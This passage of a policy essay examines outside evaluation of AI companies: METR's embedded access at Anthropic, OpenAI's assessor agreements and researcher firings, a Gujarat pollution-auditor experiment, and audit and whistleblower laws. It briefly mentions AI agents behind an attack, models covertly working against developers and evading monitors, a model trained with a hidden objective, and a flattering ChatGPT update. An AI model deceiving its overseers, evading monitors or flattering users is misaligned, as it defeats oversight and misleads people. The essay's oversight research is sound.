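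METR got much better terms from Anthropic in October. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment.

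METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic has given up the right to block them. Anthropic may ask METR to remove information only in narrow categories, such as customer data, communications protected by attorney–client privilege and details of model architecture. METR may then describe the kind of material removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified.

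Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators, and METR is the only one on the highest. Evaluators on the middle tier see less but can publish without permission. Those on the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's consent to publish. Faculty, the first evaluator Anthropic announced, is therefore on one of the two lower tiers, and as a newcomer it probably needs consent to publish its reports.

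METR's November report on the speed of Anthropic's research shows what a company can remove when it has a wider right to redact. The project began before the embedded programme and is separate from it. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The removed material included the analysis of what might slow progress down, as Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

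Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote, "We redacted a lot," in the statement that ETV Bharat reproduced. He said details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster.

Anthropic let METR publish the headline finding, even though it was awkward for a company whose chief executive had just asked everyone to slow down. But a speedup of 1.3 times and one of 3 times call for very different responses, and the redactions removed most of the evidence that might help readers judge which is closer to the truth. The October terms might have protected some of that evidence, since an explanation of why research is going faster need not include a model's architecture.

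### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, while OpenAI was still negotiating with assessors, it fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and alignment. Two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

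The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces the researchers' accounts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes OpenAI actually fired him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says the company told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies.

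OpenAI's research leaders replied that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Their statement, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, mentions a breach of trust beyond anything in the three researchers' public letter. OpenAI also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was still committed to embedding assessors.

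Outsiders can't settle this, because OpenAI has not said what information the three mishandled. Both sides could be describing the same events. An employee whose job is to talk to METR may tell it more than a policy allows and sincerely think he is doing his job.

Other OpenAI employees know that three colleagues who dealt with outside safety groups lost their jobs, but not exactly what those colleagues did wrong. Whoever is right, a cautious employee will therefore tell an embedded assessor as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce this fear without discussing the three cases by publishing a list of what its staff may tell assessors.

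### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. The table draws on statements by OpenAI and the assessors, many of which Mowshowitz quotes, and on reports by Mother Jones and NPR. WXPR published the NPR report as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model partway through training. In a reinforcement learning run, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds.

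| | METR | Apollo Research | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Did OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run produce misbehaviour that its tests and monitors missed? | Could models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and would its safeguards detect this? | How good are OpenAI's alignment tests, and what do they leave out? | What happens inside models during training, and how can OpenAI correct faults? |
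| Length | Unknown | Four months, with a team of six | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Unknown |
| Models and records | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records, all from that run | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Selected models, the tests and their results, and safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
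| Staff | Unclear | People OpenAI has approved, and others on request | Researchers OpenAI has approved | Unclear, though Goodfire's researchers will work inside OpenAI |
| Publication | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information | Two reports, after redactions, with a special rule for what employees say | Findings, after redactions, but no results about models that OpenAI uses only internally | Some findings, though the main readers are OpenAI's own researchers |
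| Payment | None, but METR gets free use of models | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

No black-box tester has had this kind of access. Apollo can compare a model's behavior with its training data, and METR can look for failures that OpenAI has missed. METR also chooses its own priorities within the run. OpenAI has provisionally agreed to a second, broader assessment in which METR would examine its monitoring systems, but they have not settled the scope.

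Goodfire looks more like a contractor, as Mowshowitz remarks. OpenAI reportedly considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. Its work may make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should not count it as a check on OpenAI.

OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under September's White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Korbak concluded that "employee-like access" had been "just an awkward overpromise". OpenAI concedes in a footnote that METR's assessment is less expansive than the one METR proposed in October. METR had wanted the same kind of access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions.

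### When an employee tells Apollo something

Apollo accepted an unusual condition on its interviews with OpenAI employees. It can publish information from these interviews only if OpenAI formally confirms it in an attestation or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to provide an attestation, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks. Apollo has access to the monitoring systems, so it could probably find the gap in the records and report it without OpenAI's help. But suppose she says that her manager told her to keep quiet about something the monitor had caught. Any proof would be in a conversation or a message on OpenAI's internal Slack, which no assessor can read. Apollo could then publish the accusation only if OpenAI confirmed it.

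Unnamed OpenAI employees made a similar accusation about executives in the German wiki case. If they had told Apollo instead of Reuters, OpenAI could have kept the accusation out of Apollo's report by denying it, unless Apollo had found other proof.

Some rule of this kind makes sense because employees can be mistaken or angry, and an outsider on a four-month stay can misunderstand them. But Apollo could deal with that by showing OpenAI each claim before publication and printing the company's reply beside it. OpenAI could then correct errors without deciding which claims the public hears.

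Apollo's right to report a refusal helps only if OpenAI rarely refuses. Apollo might ask for 20 attestations, two of which would embarrass OpenAI. If OpenAI refuses only those two, readers will guess that the missing information was damaging. If it also refuses six harmless ones, citing confidentiality, each refusal has only a one in four chance of hiding anything embarrassing. Routine secrecy would therefore protect OpenAI, much as a company protects itself by rarely looking for harm.

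### Trade secrets, rivals and stolen keys

The companies worry most that evaluators will take company secrets to rivals. Both hope for very high stock-market valuations, and much of their value lies in knowing how to train better models than their competitors. Even an honest evaluator who moves from one company to another can't forget what she learned at the first. According to Reuters, the parties have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

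That rule would be reasonable for individuals, since METR could send different people to each company. It would be a serious problem if applied to whole organisations, because few do this work and METR is working with both Anthropic and OpenAI. The parties have also discussed having company staff watch embedded teams at work. This would make it harder to steal secrets, but an engineer is unlikely to criticise her manager in front of someone who may report back to him.

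Evaluators can also lose secrets by accident. METR disclosed on 31 August that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models, and had later systematically probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either incident. Still, a small nonprofit that holds internal data from several AI companies is an obvious target, and companies have good reason to take that risk seriously.

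But the risk of theft is a better reason to keep sensitive data on company equipment than to restrict what evaluators can study. In a pilot that summer, evaluators at OpenAI used company devices that never left the building, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. If Slack messages stay on such a device, letting an assessor read them there adds little risk that a burglar at METR's office will get them.

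OpenAI's other defence is that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations. It told NPR that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Some caution is reasonable in a first attempt. But Anthropic had no standards to follow in October either, and it gave METR far more, so their absence can't explain why OpenAI offered less.

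### What bad news could these terms keep from the public?

The narrow questions could leave the most problems undetected. Amodei wanted evaluators to check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, and Mowshowitz observes that none of OpenAI's four assessments does this. If OpenAI were again as slow to warn a victim as it was with Australia's Medicare portal, none of the four assessors would be responsible for finding out. METR might also miss serious misbehaviour by an agent from a different training run.

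Transluce's first assessment covers the quality of OpenAI's tests but not what the company does with the results. Before the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT more flattering, an assessor who looked only at the tests could have found that none covered sycophancy, but not that the company had overruled its testers. The follow-up intended for 2027 would include information on how results affect release decisions, which would be an improvement if it happens.

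The ban on publishing Transluce's results about internal-only models is harder to defend. Nearly all the agents on the message board behind the Hugging Face attack ran on such a model. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed a dangerous tendency in a similar model, it could tell OpenAI but not the public. OpenAI may have good reasons to hide what an unreleased model can do, but it could do that and still let Transluce say that the tests had missed a dangerous tendency.

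The approved lists of interviewees make some findings less likely, though they would not suppress a finding an assessor had already made. Sydney Von Arx, one of the two researchers who exposed the German wiki, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". An employee who isn't on Apollo's list can still approach it, but Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. Anyone who wanted to report misconduct in confidence would probably give up at that point. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves the members of the assessors' teams, so it could keep out people who know where to look, such as the three employees it fired.

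OpenAI has promised Apollo that it won't ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. This should let Apollo publish a bad conclusion, but OpenAI may still remove the evidence for it. The company could then dispute the conclusion in public, and readers would have little besides Apollo's reputation to go on. The promise will also be hard to enforce, because the same fact is often both a trade secret and a sign of danger. A person familiar with earlier evaluations told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments.

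Anthropic could hide much less under its terms with METR, though the exception for legally privileged material needs watching. Anthropic could in principle involve lawyers in a sensitive study to keep it out of METR's report, a tactic familiar from Meta. METR could at least tell readers that Anthropic had removed privileged material.

Faculty's reports need the most caution. If Anthropic blocked one entirely, people might notice, because Anthropic has announced that Faculty is working there. They would be much less likely to notice if Anthropic approved a report only after Faculty had softened the worst passage. Anthropic could also refuse SecureBio consent to publish. Secrecy makes sense for a method of building a biological weapon, but the same veto would also let Anthropic block a plain statement that Claude's safeguards had failed.

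Under all these agreements, evaluators also have a reason to censor themselves. Rumman Chowdhury told Reuters that evaluators have "very privileged access" and know that "it comes at a cost". METR has admitted that fear of discouraging future invitations affected its wording on Hugging Face. Rules about redaction can't prevent this, because the evaluator softens the draft before the company sees it. A company could reduce the pressure by guaranteeing access for several years, whatever the evaluator publishes, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to have done so.

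## Who pays for outside assessment, and what the law requires

Evaluators who soften a report to keep a company's goodwill might be blunter if the company had no say in choosing them. Economists have tested this on pollution auditors in India, but nobody has tested it on AI evaluators.

### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996, heavily polluting factories in the state of Gujarat have had to send the regulator a yearly audit of their air and water pollution. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could lose them for filing false reports, and could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But a factory could buy a report for as little as $200, less than the measurements cost, so some auditors were presumably making up the numbers.

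Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator on all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. At a randomly chosen half, they changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, nearly double what the other factories said they paid.
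- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 50% more than the least accurate.

Near the end, the colleges also checked a sample of the factories that still hired their own auditors. In the table, "just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of it.

| | Factories that hired their own auditor | Factories under the new system |
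|---|---|---|
| Soot and dust readings that auditors reported as just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Soot and dust readings that the colleges found there | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors wrongly reported as within the limit | About 29% | About 5% |

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the factories under the new one. So the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

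Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This makes sense, because the regulator usually reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for the worst offenders. The size of the drop is less certain than the change in reporting, because capping the most extreme 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11 standard deviations.

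We can't easily tell which of the four changes mattered most, because the factories under the new system got all of them and there were too few factories to test each change separately. Reported pollution jumped when the bonuses began, which suggests that they helped, but the researchers did not assign the bonuses at random. The changes probably also depend on one another. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no checks can keep the money without doing better work. If factories still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency brings in business. An auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of taking measurements has a reason to invent them, no matter who assigned the job.

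The blogger gulzar05 (2015) objected that nobody needed a long and expensive experiment to learn that independent auditors do better than auditors whom the factories pick and pay. That may be true, but in every market that Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited firm hired its own auditor. The blogger also accepts that the study created the momentum for reform. According to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study, Gujarat's regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and repeat checks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015.

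### AI has no pollution meter

A regulator can't pay evaluators for accuracy on the most important question, which is how likely a model is to help somebody build a weapon. No instrument measures that likelihood, and two competent evaluators can disagree about it. In Gujarat, by contrast, an engineer who doubted an auditor's figure could measure the same chimney ten days later.

But it could check parts of their work. A second team could rerun some of the tests on the same version of the model, or reread a random sample of transcripts. A regulator could also plant faults and see who finds them. Anthropic's researchers tried something like this in 2025, when they trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which could only send the model inputs and read its answers, failed. A regulator could use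 such models to test evaluators before licensing them.

The reporting problem also seems milder in AI. METR has admitted softening its wording, which is much less serious than inventing a measurement, so the large drop in false readings in Gujarat is a poor guide to how much evaluators' reports would improve.

Randomly assigning evaluators to AI companies would also be harder. There are few evaluators, and METR, for one, could not take an assignment on biological weapons. Evaluators also need months to understand how a company trains and monitors its models. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year when an auditor needs time to learn a client's business.

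The experiment's most applicable lesson for AI is about the power to refuse an auditor. A factory in the experiment could not turn away its auditor or replace one who reported bad news, but AI companies can do both, even to an evaluator they don't pay.

### How evaluators pay their bills

METR, which relies on donations and free use of companies' models, announced about $71 million in commitments in August 2026. METR says in *Why donate?* that independent funding has been crucial to its freedom to pursue the most promising research.

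Assessors funded by donations don't have to fear losing a contract, but donors still influence which questions get studied. METR's supporters mostly care about catastrophic risks, so they may not fund a five-year study of teenagers and chatbots. The sum donated is also small compared with the $400 million or more a year that Anthropic and Accenture together plan to spend on evaluation.

Companies that sell evaluations can grow with demand, without relying on donations. They are also the closest equivalent to Gujarat's old auditors, because a customer that dislikes a report can hire a competitor next time.

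Government institutes depend on politicians, rather than the companies, for continued funding. A draft bill in Congress would give the American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

### A levy, assigned evaluators and limits on other business

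A levy on AI companies would be the simplest way to copy Gujarat's central fund and create the kind of shared fund that Anthropic has suggested. At 0.1% of revenue, a company with annual sales of $500 million would pay $500,000 a year, and one with sales of $50 billion would pay $50 million. Someone independent of the companies would have to decide how to spend the money, since companies that sat on the fund's board would regain much of the influence they had lost.

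American accounting has a partial version of this. After the Enron scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a board that inspects the auditors of listed companies, and the companies pay for it through a compulsory fee. The board's inspections resemble the repeat checks by the engineering colleges. But each company still hires and pays its own auditor.

A levy would not give evaluators access to AI companies, so it would work best if a regulator or another third party also assigned the evaluators. In finance, the US Senate voted in 2010 to have a board assign credit-rating agencies to certain complex securities, because the issuing banks had been choosing who rated them. The final law ordered a study instead. AI companies would probably resist as hard as the banks did, and with a better argument, because an assigned evaluator might see trade secrets worth billions of dollars.

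In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks for limits on other business. These limits are the easiest remedy to adopt and would deal with cases like Accenture's. But they would have done little in Gujarat, where the prospect of being hired for the next audit was enough to make auditors lie.

### What the laws require

Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in the summer of 2026. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) called it the only American AI law that requires outside audits. In September California passed SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate auditors but don't require anyone to hire one. The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice explains how their developers can comply.

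| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be assessed | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | Nobody, because the scheme is voluntary | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models; those that signed the code promise outside evaluation, with exceptions |
| Who picks the assessor | The developer | The developer | The developer, though the EU's AI Office can also appoint its own experts |
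| What access the assessor gets | Everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents | In effect, what the developer allows, since it can decline the audit | "Adequate" access under the code; the AI Office can demand access to the model and its source code |
| What the public sees | A summary of the audit within 30 days | A state register of auditors | Summaries of the company's safety framework and model reports, where necessary |
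| Penalty | Civil penalties, which only the attorney general can seek | None for declining an audit | Up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Illinois audit covers whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the auditor must assess the company's internal controls, have technical expertise in AI safety, and follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have had such standards for decades, but they barely exist for frontier AI, so the first auditors will largely write them.

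According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which described the bill before it became law, the auditor and the developer may have no financial interest in each other apart from the fee, which can't depend on the result. But the developer hires the auditor each year and can switch to another the next. Gujarat's old system also had certificates, technical requirements and penalties for false reports, and its auditors still lied. Illinois has the advantage of publicity, since a developer must put a "high-level summary" of each audit on its website, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The developer must also keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterwards, so a court could demand it if the model later causes harm.

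In California, SB 813 sets up "independent verification organizations", which must meet state requirements on expertise and methods. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary and says it takes effect on 1 January. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity.

A company that expects a bad report can avoid California's scheme altogether. The scheme could still put some pressure on it if most of its rivals took part, because customers might then suspect the one company without an audit, as Grossman's buyers suspect a box with no label. This would require customers to know that the audits exist. (An analysis by the California Senate Rules Committee, *SB 813* (2026), lists the advocacy group Fathom as the bill's source.)

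The EU has the strongest powers. The AI Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to test them and reduce the dangers, and presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The code of practice requires companies that sign it to have outsiders evaluate these models too, unless the model is no riskier than one the company has already shown to be safe, or the company has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. A company could use the second exception without searching very hard, though it has to explain itself to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. Signing the code is optional, and Meta refused in 2025.

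Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on these models. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, called it the first regulator with binding authority over frontier AI. The office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. An expert the office appoints would be the closest equivalent in AI to Gujarat's assigned auditors, because the company could not choose or dismiss that expert.

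### The White House accord and the FRONTIER Act

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on advanced AI. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company could dismiss its auditor after a bad report without breaking any law. In October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force".

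The accord has had at least one practical effect, since OpenAI counted its November agreements with assessors towards its commitments under it. But signatories can evidently still negotiate what assessors examine and what access they get.

Congress is considering a stricter law. The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July as H.R. 9925, would require large developers to undergo independent audits and report serious safety incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill grew out of a June draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Under that draft, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue would hire a licensed auditor every six months and give the auditor full access to its records, staff and systems. Broadband Breakfast reported proposed fines of up to $1 million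 per violation per day.

Under a bill that would require outside reviews of AI models, the developer would still hire the auditor, but the government could take away the auditor's licence. OpenAI supports the review requirement, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

The bill might also replace the audits in Illinois before they begin. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. By 1 December, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Her version would override only weaker state laws and would add audits of AI systems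 that help build their successors.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. Any bill that has not passed by then must be reintroduced, so American companies will probably enter 2027 without any legal duty to give outsiders access.

### Would mandatory audits become box-ticking?

According to the law firm Cooley (2026), the Illinois law shifts from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to demonstrate that their procedures work. But each developer writes its own safety framework, and a vague one is easy to comply with. If a company promises outside testing only when feasible, as OpenAI once did, an auditor could find that it had done no outside testing and still conclude that it had kept its promise.

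Routine checks can still be useful. An auditor who asked every year for proof that each promised safeguard was running would have had a decent chance of finding the 11-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers, even with existing evaluation methods. Illinois should get this kind of benefit from its law, but a compliance audit probably won't reveal whether a model has learned to hide its intentions.

Critics also worry that audits favour large companies. A $5 million audit would cost a developer with $500 million in revenue 1% of that revenue, but one with $50 billion only 0.01%. Exempting smaller developers, as the June draft did, removes most of this disadvantage but leaves out a small company that trains a dangerous model. A levy in proportion to revenue would allow audits to cover small developers without charging them a larger share of their revenue.

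In Saxena's report, Representative Sam Liccardo says that both the large developers and safety advocates already support third-party auditing. A company may support audits because it wants, for instance, one national rule instead of several state ones, so OpenAI's support doesn't show that audits are weak or designed to hurt its rivals. But companies have good reason to prefer a system in which they pick the auditor.

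A harder objection is that a law could lock in today's tests when nobody yet knows how to measure the most important risks. Fathom (2026) replies that the FRONTIER Act sets the goal of adequately mitigating catastrophic risk and lets competing verifiers improve their methods. If a verifier's work fails in practice, the government can revoke its licence.

Gujarat's experience is a reason to be cautious about this plan. Its auditors also competed for work, and its regulator could strike off dishonest ones, but competition drove the price of an audit below the cost of doing one. Because the company under audit is the customer, competition rewards auditors for giving that company what it wants.

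Judging a verifier by its failures is also slow when those failures are rare disasters. A careless verifier that lets through a 1% chance of catastrophe each year would still have about a 90% chance of a clean record after ten years. Repeated tests and planted faults would expose it much sooner, so the law should require them from the start.

Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, objects to the FRONTIER Act on more practical grounds, arguing that oversight begins too late if nobody made records at the time. The Hugging Face investigators had a similar problem when they could not run OpenAI's deactivated research model. A duty to preserve the logs and a usable copy of the model after a serious incident would cost little compared with a yearly audit and would make any later investigation much better.

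### Protection for employees who report risks

Auditors examine what a company has agreed to show them or is legally required to show them. Most of what the public knows about social-media platforms' internal research came from leaks and the lawsuits that followed. Laws that protect employees who leak such research may therefore matter as much as laws on auditors.

SB 53, California's 2025 frontier AI law, requires large AI companies to disclose their safety procedures and protects whistleblowers (Nolan, 2025, *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*). A company can't use a contract to stop covered employees from reporting, so an agreement like the one OpenAI gave departing staff until 2024 would be much harder to use against them. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue and recover their lawyers' fees, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

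Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send whistleblowers monthly updates and give directors a quarterly summary. Employees can also call a hotline run by the state's attorney general. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

The quarterly summaries could be more useful than they sound. If the OpenAI employees who went to Reuters about the German wiki had been able to use such a channel, the board would have heard about the wiki within three months, even if the executives had not wanted it to.

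But California's law would not have protected Frances Haugen if she had worked at an AI company. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and she was a product manager. Those employees can report only violations of the law itself and catastrophic dangers, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A study that found a chatbot was making lonely teenagers lonelier would not qualify. Older laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but a company generally breaks no law by keeping such a study to itself. Haugen complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that Facebook had misled its investors, and an AI employee with a similar study might have to make a similar argument.

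The law also protects employees' reports only if they go to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or managers or colleagues with the power to deal with the problem. An embedded evaluator is not on that list, so these provisions would probably not have covered Tomek Korbak's conversations with METR, even if his account of his dismissal is entirely right.

EU law protects whistleblowers more. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, and it protects people who go to the press if the authorities fail to act or the public is in imminent danger. But the directive covers only reports of breaches, and much of what social-media platforms hid was legal.

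American lawmakers could fix part of this by letting employees lawfully share information with outside evaluators, and by covering research on harm to users as well as catastrophes. An engineer who knew that a monitor had been off for two weeks could then tell Apollo Research without first working out whether the gap was dangerous enough for the law to apply.
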